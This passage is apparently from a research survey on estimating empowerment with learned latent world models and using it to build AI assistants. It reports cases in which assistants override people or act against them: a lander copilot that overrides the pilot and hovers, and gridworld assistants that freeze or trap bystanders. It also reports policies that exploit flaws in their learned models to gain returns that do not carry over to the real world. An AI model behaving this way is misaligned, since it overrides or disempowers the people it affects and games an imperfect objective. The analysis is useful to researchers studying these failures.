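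The building block is a lemma in *How to Achieve the Capacity of Asymmetric Channels* (2014). If two distributions over M values differ by δ, their entropies differ by at most δ log(M − 1) + h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. Mutual information is H(Z′) − H(Z′ | A), and for small δ the lemma limits the change in each of these two terms. For every source distribution, the mutual information therefore changes by at most the sum of the two limits. The last step, which *Continuity of Channel Parameters and Operations under Various DMC Topologies* (2017) sets out, is that if two functions are never more than a certain amount apart, their maxima aren't either. This gives

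|E_real − E_model| ≤ 2 [ δ log(M − 1) + h(δ) ].

*Efficient Approximation of Channel Capacities* (2014) gives an explicit bound of the same general form, with a different measure of distance.

With a finite number of outcomes, the empowerment error must therefore go to zero as the model becomes exact, but the guarantee is weak at realistic levels of accuracy. In the earlier 10 by 10 maze, ten-step empowerment differed by 1.91 bits between the best and worst cells. If each one-step prediction is off by at most 0.01 in total variation, ten-step predictions can be off by up to 0.1. The formula then allows an empowerment error of 2.26 bits, which is larger than that difference. To guarantee an error below 0.1 bits, the one-step error would have to be about 0.0003.

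The bound also grows with the size of the state space. For black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, log2 M is 400, so an error of δ = 0.01 allows the estimate to change by about 8 bits. If there are only a few actions, starting from H(A) − H(A | Z′) gives a tighter bound. The source fixes H(A), so the model affects only H(A | Z′). A lemma in *On the Continuity of the Secrecy Capacity* (2014) bounds the change in this term using the number of actions instead of the number of outcomes. With five actions and δ = 0.01, the error is below 0.4 bits even for camera images. But the inputs of a ten-step channel are action sequences. Five actions give nearly ten million of these, and with δ = 0.1 the lemma allows an error of more than 10 bits.

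No proof could remove the dependence on size. Suppose an agent has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible actions, none of which has any effect, but a model wrongly predicts that the outcome reveals the exact action 1% of the time. The total variation error is only 0.01 for every action, yet the model's empowerment is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 bits, while the true value is zero. With continuous actions and outcomes, a total variation error this small can cause an arbitrarily large error in empowerment.

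The bound requires δ to hold for every action, but a test on recorded data measures the average error over the actions taken. In Jung and colleagues' example with 100 actions, if the model predicts an effect that one action does not have, the average error is 0.01 but the largest error is 1. Total variation is also too strict for continuous states with little noise. If the real outcome is exactly 1.000 and the model predicts exactly 1.001, the distance is 1, the maximum, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

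### Evidence from agents that maximise reward

Most of the evidence about such errors comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call the problem model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026) describes it as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to achieve high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly says that this differs from ordinary prediction because the policy searches for actions with high predicted returns, so it can find where the model is wrong.

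Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, prove that the problem is almost unavoidable in principle. They call a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true dynamics. When policies can vary continuously, every model that doesn't reproduce the true ranking exactly is exploitable, apart from trivial cases. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair or that the loss will be large.

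They therefore also ask when the model and reality can strongly disagree. Let ε be the size of disagreement one is willing to tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. No pair of policies can exceed it as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

With ε = 1 and a total variation error of 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it to only 101 steps.

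These results assume a finite number of states and a reward that does not depend on the model. Estimated empowerment breaks the second assumption because it is computed from the model. A model error can distort both the predicted outcomes of actions and the empowerment estimated at those outcomes. The safe horizon is therefore likely to be too long for an empowerment-seeking policy.

Experimental results are mixed. Berger and colleagues found that Dreamer-type models systematically overestimated rewards along imagined paths, probably because those paths are drawn toward familiar regions, where a trained agent does well. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a controller planned with a learned latent model to swing up a two-link arm, and predicted returns differed little from actual returns over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to the short prediction horizon and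 to replanning at every step. The result covers only one task, and the paper cautions that models of other environments may be less accurate.

### Remedies, and whether anyone has tried them on empowerment

| Remedy | What the tests measured |
|---|---|
| Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty | Reward |
| Stopping rollouts where the model is unsure | Reward |
| Bonuses for uncertainty, with new data | Empowerment, on a pendulum |
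| Short horizons | Reward and empowerment |
| Correcting the latent state with observations | Prediction, reward, and the behaviour of empowerment-seeking policies |

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. They should agree where they have enough data, so disagreement is a sign that data is lacking. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found that reward increased with ensemble size, with little gain beyond five members. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, penalise the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) compares one member with the rest to get a score that should rise with the model's total variation error, δ. The capacity bound requires the value of δ, so a score that only rises with δ can't replace it in the formula.

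One simple way to estimate empowerment with an ensemble is to average the members' predictions and then calculate the capacity. Because capacity is convex in the channel, the result can't exceed the average of the separate estimates. For the broken switch, it would approach zero if the members had learned from independent trials, but members trained on the same recording may share its chance patterns. Averaging can also underestimate empowerment. If three of five models predict that a reliable switch has normal wiring and two predict that the wiring is reversed, each gives 1 bit, but the averaged channel gives only 0.03 bits. The agent really has 1 bit of influence and would learn how the switch is wired from a single push.

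Salge and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2013. Uncertainty in a model lowers the empowerment it assigns to a state, and they asked how an agent could distinguish states that are truly random from those it doesn't yet know well. Treating both as noise is often merely cautious when estimating reward, but the distinction is essential for empowerment because only real noise reduces an agent's influence. Infoprop, a method used in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separates the two kinds of uncertainty within a simulated path and restricts rollouts to regions where the model is sufficiently certain. In principle, one could calculate empowerment with the real noise alone and report the model uncertainty separately. However, Berger and colleagues found that in a latent space, measured model uncertainty can shrink while the error grows.

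Jung and colleagues tested a correction for model uncertainty that raises empowerment estimates instead of penalising them. The more uncertain the model's predictions for a state, the closer the agent moves that state's score to log N, the maximum for N action sequences. With 125 sequences the maximum is 6.97 bits, so a state with an estimate of 2 bits and an uncertainty halfway between the extremes scores 4.48 bits. The agent then visits such states, and every ten steps it retrains its model on what it has seen. It reached the upright position in its first episode, after about 250 transitions, and settled into steady behaviour after three episodes. RMAX, a standard algorithm that also explores uncertain states but maximises a reward for balancing, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. The two agents used different kinds of model, so the difference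 isn't due to empowerment alone. The raised scores are useful for exploration but should not count as estimates of influence. If the model has to be learned from a fixed recording, a penalty would be safer.

Short horizons limit how far errors can accumulate. Jung and colleagues needed only three steps for the pendulum. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) measures empowerment using latent models instead of a simulator, and reports skill sets as large as those of the leading method that needs one. It leaves longer-term empowerment to future work. Shortening the horizon also changes what is measured, as in the earlier comparison of a closed room with an open plain. Karl and colleagues' sum of one-step values doesn't entirely prevent errors from accumulating, because during training the policy still follows a simulated path between the states where those values are estimated.

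Karl and colleagues corrected the latent state with new observations when they ran their policies, and judged the result by how the agents behaved. Berger and colleagues give more direct evidence that such corrections help. When observations updated the latent state at every step, one-step predictions of position and reward stayed accurate from familiar states, and the error from unfamiliar ones shrank. For empowerment, though, these corrections improve only the latent state from which the estimate starts.

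One can also evaluate the variational bound in the real environment, because Barber and Agakov's inequality holds for any q, including one learned from a faulty model. An experimenter draws actions from the trained source, executes them, encodes the results and averages ln q − ln ω. Apart from sampling error, this average can't exceed the real empowerment of the states tested. For the switch with a modelled failure rate of one in a hundred, it is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.92 inside the model and a true value of 0.53. Retraining q on the real outcomes would raise the real-environment bound towards 0.53. A large drop from the score inside the model to the score in the real environment shows that the model is wrong about the actions on which the estimate depends. This test requires the agent to carry out the actions, including any that are slow, expensive or dangerous.

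## Estimating a human's empowerment instead of the agent's own

An assistant trained to raise a person's empowerment needs an estimate of it. The calculation has the same form as before, but the channel's input is now the person's action and its output is a later state. Everything that happens in between is part of the channel, including the assistant's actions.

### The assistant is part of the channel

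Write a_H for the person's action, a_R for the assistant's action and π_R for the assistant's policy. Over one step, the channel is

p(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_R(a_R | s) p(s′ | s, a_H, a_R),

where the sum runs over the assistant's actions. The person's empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E_H(s; π_R) = max over ω(a_H | s) I(A_H; S′ | s).

Suppose a person can turn a lamp on or off with a reliable switch. If a robot leaves the lamp alone, the person has 1 bit of influence over it. If the robot reverses the person's choice at random one time in ten, the person has 0.53 bits, and if it always turns the lamp off again, the person has none. Training the robot therefore changes the person's influence, which is the quantity that guides the training, and a planning network q fitted to the old channel no longer matches the new one.

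A person can also have influence through the assistant. Someone who can't reach the switch but can give orders to an obedient robot also has 1 bit, but loses it if the robot breaks down. Repeating the calculation with an idle assistant would measure the person's unaided influence.

Averaging over a_R assumes the person can't tell what the assistant is about to do. If the person can see the assistant reaching for the switch and choose accordingly, the estimate should condition on a_R, just as it conditions on the wiring when an agent can tell how its switch is wired. Over several steps, the assistant also reacts to what the person has done, so a simulation has to run π_R alongside each sequence of human actions.

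### What the world model has to supply

A typical robot's world model takes one action as input, the robot's own, and treats people as part of the surroundings. It may predict that a person will turn left at the end of a corridor, but it has no input for asking what would happen if they turned right. Estimating the person's empowerment requires a latent transition with separate inputs for the two actions,

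p(z′ | z, a_H, a_R),

and accurate predictions for actions the person did not take. A deep variational Bayes filter could accept a second action vector without much trouble. The predictions are harder to get right, because people have habits. If someone has never opened the balcony door, the network has to guess what would happen if they did.

A robot can log its own motor commands, and a person's actions are easy to record when they go through a keyboard or joystick. In an ordinary room, though, they have to be inferred from video. A network can be trained to infer each action from the images before and after it, but the inferred action can then include any change between the two images, even one the person didn't cause. If the wind slams a door as a person walks past, the network may encode the slam as part of the person's action, and the empowerment estimate will then include control over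 the door.

The encoder also has to keep information about what the person affects. An encoder trained only to predict a robot's actions could discard objects that only the person moves, just as AC-State discarded the agents whose actions it didn't learn from.

### When the person sees more than the model

Suppose dark clouds gather on half of all days and always bring rain, and a person opens an umbrella exactly when they see clouds. If the latent state omits the clouds, the model learns that rain always follows an open umbrella and never follows a closed one. The person's estimated control over the rain is then 1 bit, although their true control is zero. If they misread the sky one day in ten, the estimate is still 0.53 bits.

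More recordings of the same kind don't correct the error. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal it, because umbrellas predict rain just as well there. The earlier limit on how merged starting situations can affect a one-step estimate doesn't apply here, because the person can see the clouds that the latent state omits.

Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule that any information the policy uses but the model lacks acts as a confounder, a hidden common cause of action and outcome. In their example, an agent enters a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy is worth 1, hugging the grizzly −0.5, and running away 0, so always hugging earns 0.25 on average. But if the recorded agent mostly hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies, a model that doesn't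 represent the bear learns that a hug is worth nearly 1. An agent planning with this model will enter the forest rather than stay at home for a reward of 0.6, even though the best behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. Rezende and colleagues also mention a human case, in which a model could learn that leaving hospital makes people healthier.

The designers of an artificial agent can fix this problem because they control how it chooses actions. They can make it act without regard to what it sees, although Rezende and colleagues warn that this takes an enormous amount of data in complex environments. Or they can record a variable that lies between the agent's internal state and its action and give that variable to the model, but nobody can record such a variable in a person.

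Assistance makes the problem worse because it can change how the person behaves. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that a confounded model is not robust to changes in the behaviour policy. If an assistant starts warning a person about rain, they will carry the umbrella on different days, and the old association between umbrellas and rain will no longer hold.

Adding the clouds to the latent state removes the error in this example. More generally, if c stands for circumstances that account for every common cause of an action x and an outcome y, the effect of setting the action is

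p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(c) p(y | x, c),

where do(x) means that something sets x regardless of the circumstances. For empowerment, one would keep c in the starting state and calculate the capacity separately for cloudy and clear days. Either way, the person must sometimes take each action in each situation. If they never go out under dark clouds without an umbrella, the recordings can't show what would happen. The recordings also can't prove that c is complete.

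Experiments don't need that assumption. A volunteer could toss a coin to decide whether to open the umbrella, which is practical for harmless actions over a few steps. An assistant could also randomise its own behaviour, for example by offering the umbrella on randomly chosen days. If the offers change how often the person opens it, and can't affect the rain in any other way, comparing days with and without an offer shows whether umbrellas cause rain.

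If the model predicts one step at a time, a person's goals are less of a problem than their knowledge, because a goal affects the next state only through the person's action, which the model receives as an input. Over a longer interval, the same goal can influence both the first action and, through later actions, the final state, so the calculation has to set those later actions as well.

### AvE: rewarding a variety of reachable states

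Work on assistance has mostly used simpler estimates. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, believed they were the first to apply the idea of empowerment to assisting real users. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, adds a bonus to the assistant's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human(s).

The assistant learned while people were playing, so the bonus had to be quick to compute. Du and colleagues ran random action sequences in the simulator and used the variance of the final states as a proxy for empowerment. The method does not use a learned dynamics model.

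Variance is a rough proxy for the number of distinguishable outcomes. Two equally likely outcomes at −10 and +10 have a variance of 100 and can carry 1 bit, while eleven equally likely outcomes at the whole numbers from −5 to 5 have a variance of 10 but can carry 3.46 bits. Random gusts of wind also raise the variance without giving anyone influence. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes noise that is weak and the same everywhere.

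Their first test was a gridworld in which heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. They compared empowerment with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the person's destination from their movements. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
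| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Empowerment from counting end states | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clue about the goal, and neither made progress. Empowerment avoided this failure but took longer, so goal inference is the better choice when the list of goals is short and correct.

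The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot that couldn't see the flags received the pilot's commands and could override them. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, one with the empowerment bonus and one without. The bonus raised their average landing rate from 17% to 33%. They also rated their control over the lander higher with the bonus (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

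The improvement is clear, but the bonus didn't measure the pilot's influence. It came from the variance of ten random flights from the current state, and that variance doesn't depend on who is steering. A copilot that ignored the pilot could therefore earn the same bonus. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover.

### ESR: comparing recorded futures

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, made the estimate depend on what the person actually does. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), uses contrastive estimation to learn three representations:

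- φ(s, a_R, a_H) encodes the situation and both actions;
- φ′(s, a_R) leaves out the person's action;
- ψ(s⁺) encodes a future state.

The assistant's reward is

r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)]ᵀ ψ(s⁺),

which estimates, up to a constant, how much more likely the future s⁺ becomes once one knows the person's action. Both terms include the assistant's current action, so its choice doesn't count as noise. In an ablation on the gridworld, leaving out a_R made learning worse, especially with many blocks.

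Myers and colleagues describe φ as a sort of latent-space model because it predicts the representation of a future state. But ESR has no transition function to apply step after step. It learns from the futures that follow when the person and the assistant act together, rather than from simulated ones.

ESR therefore estimates effective empowerment. If a person never tries a locked door, the assistant gets no reward for unlocking it until the person's behaviour changes. The estimate also shares the weakness of EELMA, the method for language-model agents, because a person's action can predict the future merely by revealing their goal.

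The paper's main theorem shows that, for sufficiently long horizons, the square root of effective empowerment is at most β/e times the person's average reward, where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The proof treats the person's reward function as the link between their actions and distant states. That makes sense for an assistant meant to help people reach their goals, but it means the theorem doesn't bound causal influence. The theorem also assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state remains reachable, so it doesn't cover cases where something is permanently broken.

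In the gridworld with two blocks, ESR ended with about the same reward as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. Myers and colleagues then used images from Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a policy trained by imitation as the human player. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

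| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison because it matched or beat the other two methods nearly everywhere. ESR outperformed it by 21% to 40%. In one kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the simulated person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full.

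No real people took part in the experiments. The method also needs access to the human's actions, and the assistant has to learn by trial and error. Myers and colleagues warn that maximising empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, a couple who have a child lose many options for travel, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

### Stopping where a programmer's choices begin

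Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer. It takes an existing program, cuts it at a random point, and asks a language model how likely the actual continuation was. The training example is the longest continuation that satisfies

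−log₂ p(continuation | program so far) < η.

The justification is that the programmer's next piece of text can't carry more information about the later program than its own entropy. If a language model can predict the text, its entropy is low and the programmer would have little influence by writing it, so the assistant may as well write it for them.

This reasoning assumes that the language model's probabilities match the programmer's and that one observed continuation gives a usable estimate of the entropy. Although predictable text carries little influence, unpredictable text may carry little too. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does. Empower never estimates the effect of a choice on later text, and it uses no dynamics model.

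Ellis and colleagues first tested it on 554 programming problems, with a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, simulating the programmer. The simulated programmer solved 17% to 18% of the problems with each of three assistants. When the same assistants were trained or limited in other ways, it solved at most about 10%. With another model as the programmer, the advantage was sometimes much smaller. For one assistant, the rates were 21.8% and 19.8%.

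Eighteen people then compared an Empower assistant with an untrained one limited to 20 tokens, or word fragments, per suggestion. Of the 18, 78% said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

The human study used a much looser threshold than the simulation. In the simulation, η = 0.32 meant that a training continuation needed a probability of at least about 80%. In the human study, η = 4, which people had preferred in a pilot study, lowered this to about 6%. The Empower assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. A baseline matched for suggestion length and frequency would have tested this.

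### The missing latent-model estimate

No published system appears to estimate a person's empowerment by simulating futures in a learned latent world model. Du and colleagues considered existing estimators too slow for learning with people, and Myers and colleagues avoided dynamics models because they are hard to learn in complex environments.

The nearest system is a robot that moves through crowds. Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the empowerment of the people around the robot with the same variational bound as Karl and colleagues. They trained a source network for hypothetical human actions, a planning network q and a transition network. But the state was a hand-designed grid around each person, showing the neighbours' positions and speeds. They also estimated empowerment only one step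 ahead.

In simulations with the empowerment-seeking robot and five pedestrians, the pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, the same as when they couldn't see the robot and so never had to avoid it. They took 10.7 seconds with the best comparable robot, which had no empowerment reward. The empowerment-seeking robot took 10.9 seconds for its own journey instead of 10.6, but it moved more smoothly.

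These results show that the reward produced considerate behaviour, but the published description leaves doubt about the empowerment estimate. The stored experience includes the robot's action but no human action, and the training formula doesn't specify which action the transition network receives. If it receives the robot's action, the network can't learn the effects of people's movements.

Someone could build the missing system by giving a deep variational Bayes filter two action inputs and running the assistant's policy inside the simulation. A small two-player gridworld would be a good first test, since one can compute exact empowerment values and randomise the simulated person's actions.

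### What happens to other people

An assistant can raise one person's empowerment by lowering another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in a gridworld with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained to help only the user. They define the bystander's loss as

D = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant),

where J_B adds up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting for less. A positive D means that the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. The reference assistant acts at random.

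They generated 100 layouts of 5 by 5 cells for each of four sets of abilities, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | User's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
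| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Assistants caused these losses in different ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others narrowed a passage and stayed in it, or repeatedly froze the bystander when the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers goals treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop it. The empowerment estimate already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it has less reason to freeze them.

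The 96% figure is striking, but the others are harder to interpret. The definition counts any decrease in the bystander's empowerment, however small. If the rates were computed directly from it, an assistant with no systematic effect would seem to disempower the bystander in about half the layouts. The rates also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout the bystander started out trapped, and the trained assistant never moved the box that blocked the way. A random assistant sometimes frees the bystander by accident, so leaving the box in place counts as disempowerment, even though the bystander would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

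The published estimator is also narrower than the definition. It measures how one action affects the bystander's own position three steps later, and it uses the simulator instead of a learned model. After the first action everyone moves at random, including the assistant. The estimate therefore reflects where the trained assistant has left the boxes, but the channel doesn't include the assistant's policy. If the assistant is standing in a doorway, the estimate is the same whether its policy would keep it there or move it away.

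Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective with equal weight. They used 110 new layouts with keys, and in 106 of them an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. Using this objective outside a gridworld would require knowing which actions are available to each bystander, and a world model would need a separate action input for each.

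## Whether the latent space keeps the distinctions a person cares about

An assistant can use the right actions and an accurate model of their effects, and still estimate a person's influence over the wrong things. Suppose a machine dispenses someone's medicine. They care whether the tablets come out, but not how the motor hums. If the latent state records the hum but not whether the tablets come out, the empowerment estimate can be high even though it omits the person's influence over getting their medicine.

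### A condition for including what matters

Let S′ be the full later state, and let g be a function that sorts such states into the classes the person cares about, such as "tablets in the tray" and "no tablets". Write G = g(S′) for the resulting class. The person's control over G, starting from a situation s, is the capacity of the channel from their action to G:

C_G(s) = max over ω(a_H | s) of I(A_H; G | s).

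Latent empowerment, E_Z(s), is the same maximum with the later latent state Z′ in place of G. To keep model errors out of the comparison, we again assume that the latent dynamics are exact and that both calculations start from the same s.

First suppose that some function computes G from Z′. By the data-processing inequality, G then carries no more information about the action than Z′ does, whatever the source distribution. Let ω* be the source that gives the person the most control over G, and write I* for mutual information under that source. Then

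C_G(s) = I*(A_H; G | s) ≤ I*(A_H; Z′ | s) ≤ E_Z(s).

The last step holds because E_Z is a maximum over all sources, including ω*. Latent empowerment is therefore an upper bound on the person's control over G. If it is zero, they have no control over the tablets, but they may also have none when it is high, because the dispenser can jam while the lamp goes on working. So an assistant can raise latent empowerment without increasing the person's control over G.

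If no function computes G from Z′, there may be no ceiling. Suppose the person has m actions, each leading to a different class of outcome, so C_G = log m. Suppose also that the latent state records only the weather outside. The weather has the same distribution whatever the person does, so I(A_H; Z′ | s) is zero for every source, and so is E_Z. The person fully controls G, but an assistant guided by E_Z could switch off the dispenser without lowering the estimate.

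Many encoders will fall somewhere in between, and keep G imperfectly. Splitting the joint information with the chain rule gives

I(A_H; G | s) ≤ I(A_H; G, Z′ | s) = I(A_H; Z′ | s) + I(A_H; G | Z′, s).

The last term can't exceed H(G | Z′, s), the uncertainty about G that remains once one knows the latent state. With the source ω*, this becomes

C_G(s) ≤ E_Z(s) + H(G | Z′, s).

One can estimate the remaining uncertainty by training a network to predict G from Z′. If the predictions are nearly always right under ω*, latent empowerment is at most slightly lower than the person's control over G.

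### Counting distinctions without weighing them

Now suppose the encoder keeps everything in the house that the person cares about. They can set the lamp to any of eight colours, which gives 3 bits of empowerment, and have the dispenser release tablets or not, which gives 1 bit, for a total of 4 bits. Then an electrical fault forces the assistant to choose which one of the two devices to keep running. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment keeps the lamp, because that leaves the person with 3 bits instead of 1.

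The latent state has lost nothing here and the model is exact, but empowerment counts the outcomes a person can bring about without weighting them by importance. This affects smaller decisions too. If the dispenser does the opposite of what the person asks one time in ten, repairing it adds 0.47 bits. Giving the lamp four more colours adds 0.58 bits, so the assistant would add the colours instead.

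A more careful choice of G helps up to a point. If the person cares only whether the light is warm or cool, sorting the eight colours into those two classes reduces the lamp to 1 bit, and the two devices tie. Sorting can remove a difference that doesn't matter, but it can't make one remaining difference count for more than another, as weights can. In the original example, the objective w₁C_lamp + w₂C_dispenser favours the dispenser once w₂ is more than three times w₁. But the weights express the person's preferences, and empowerment was attractive partly because an assistant wouldn't have to infer them.

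### Measuring at the person's own senses

One way to avoid choosing G is to let the person's senses determine which outcomes count. The original 2005 definition ended the channel at the agent's own sensor. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) applied empowerment to robots that work with people. They proposed it as a practical way to pursue aims similar to those of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Their scenarios are proofs of principle. They claim as an advantage that the robot needs no explicit, verbal understanding of human language and conventions. It doesn't need a concept of medicine, because the tablets affect the channel if the person can see them.

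With a latent world model, this approach requires predicting what the person will perceive, often from a camera across the room. The encoder therefore has to keep whatever the person would see or hear.

But measuring empowerment at a person's senses can overstate it. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell points out that a mirror gives someone a high-capacity channel from their movements to their eyes but little added power over the world. In a text-based world, a command that echoes what the agent types would do the same. Cannell therefore prefers to end the channel at the state of the world as the agent's model represents it, so what the latent state contains matters again.

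People also care about things they can't sense. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth points out that people may value the happiness of strangers they will never meet. He adds that people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Similarly, replacing the medicine in the dispenser with chalk tablets that look and taste the same leaves the person's sensory empowerment unchanged, at least until they become ill.

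### Relying on a long horizon

Over a month, the chalk tablets do make a difference. Suppose the person will be confined to bed without medicine, but could go to any of 32 places around town with it. A month from now, keeping the lamp would leave them 3 bits of influence, and keeping the dispenser at least 5. With this longer horizon, the assistant keeps the dispenser instead of the lamp, even though nobody has told it that medicine matters.

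Cannell's argument generalises this. Health, money and knowledge are useful for nearly any long-term goal, so he expects that an assistant that increases someone's long-term empowerment will usually serve their values, whatever those are. He states this using a discount factor β, which sets how much later outcomes count. Let V(w_t) be what the person values about the world at time t, and P(w_t) a measure of their power. As β approaches 1, he argues, plans that maximise Σ βᵗP(w_t) become equivalent to plans that maximise Σ βᵗV(w_t), for a wide class of values. He supports this by citing theorems about convergence, but doesn't derive the result for human values.

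In the discussion below the essay, Charlie Steiner objects that an AI seeking to empower him would want him to accumulate resources and never spend them. Another commenter mentions tourists who board a deep-sea submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. These people deliberately give up options, and an assistant that maximised their empowerment would try to stop them. Cannell replies that much apparent spending converts one kind of power into another, as when spending money on an evening with friends strengthens friendships. He also concedes that long-term empowerment covers only the long-term part of a person's values, and suggests learning the short-term part separately. This matters for the latent space because someone may care about a photograph of their parents that will never affect what they can do, and estimating long-term empowerment does not require the encoder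 to keep information about it.

The choice of horizon is also a problem. Du and colleagues' lunar-lander copilot hovered when the empowerment bonus was too large, and one commenter cites this as evidence that empowerment isn't safe to maximise. Cannell answers that the game is too short, and that a pilot with limited fuel and a life to lead after landing would gain empowerment by landing safely. He reports a similar effect in gridworld tests by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, where an assistant with a short planning horizon blocked the path of the agent it was helping, to keep it out of a narrow tunnel. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved aside and let the agent reach a reward at the end. The commenter reasonably replies that too short a horizon is myopic, while an assistant with too long a horizon would never let people spend their money, and that the definition of empowerment doesn't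 specify which horizon to use.

A different objection is that influence may be useless to the person who has it. One commenter imagines an AI that puts someone in front of a box, encrypts their actions and lets the result decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would determine that fate, but they couldn't choose a good one.

A partial remedy is to base the estimate on a model of what the person knows and can work out, as well as a model of the world. Suppose eight buttons set the lamp's eight colours, and someone secretly reshuffles the buttons every evening. As with the switch whose wiring was hidden, a single press gives the person no control, but a calculation that includes today's arrangement puts their control at 3 bits. Cannell raises a related difficulty himself. Some sequence of keystrokes would transfer billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to you, and a simple capacity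 calculation counts that as influence even though you could never work out the sequence. He suggests considering only the states an agent could realistically reach.

A long horizon is also harder for the latent world model to predict. The model has to encode the difference between medicine and chalk in its current latent state, then predict the effect of that difference over a month as its errors accumulate.

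### Evidence that abilities rise and fall together

Cannell's claim relies on different goals requiring many of the same abilities. There is some experimental evidence for this, although it comes from a game with no people in it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue an auxiliary goal. With one such goal, the agent receives

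R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|.

Here R is the task reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. Q(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could expect to collect starting with action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.

The game was SafeLife, a version of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones, but nothing for green patterns. Turner and colleagues measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed the green patterns, which represent things the designers care about but left out of the reward.

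Turner and colleagues derived the auxiliary reward from a latent space. They collected 100,000 images from an agent moving at random and trained an autoencoder to compress each image into a single number, which served as the reward. The table compares agents trained with the penalty to agents trained by the same algorithm without it.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
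|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The size of the effect is uncertain. In another set of runs on the easy task, the default settings left just over half of the side effects.

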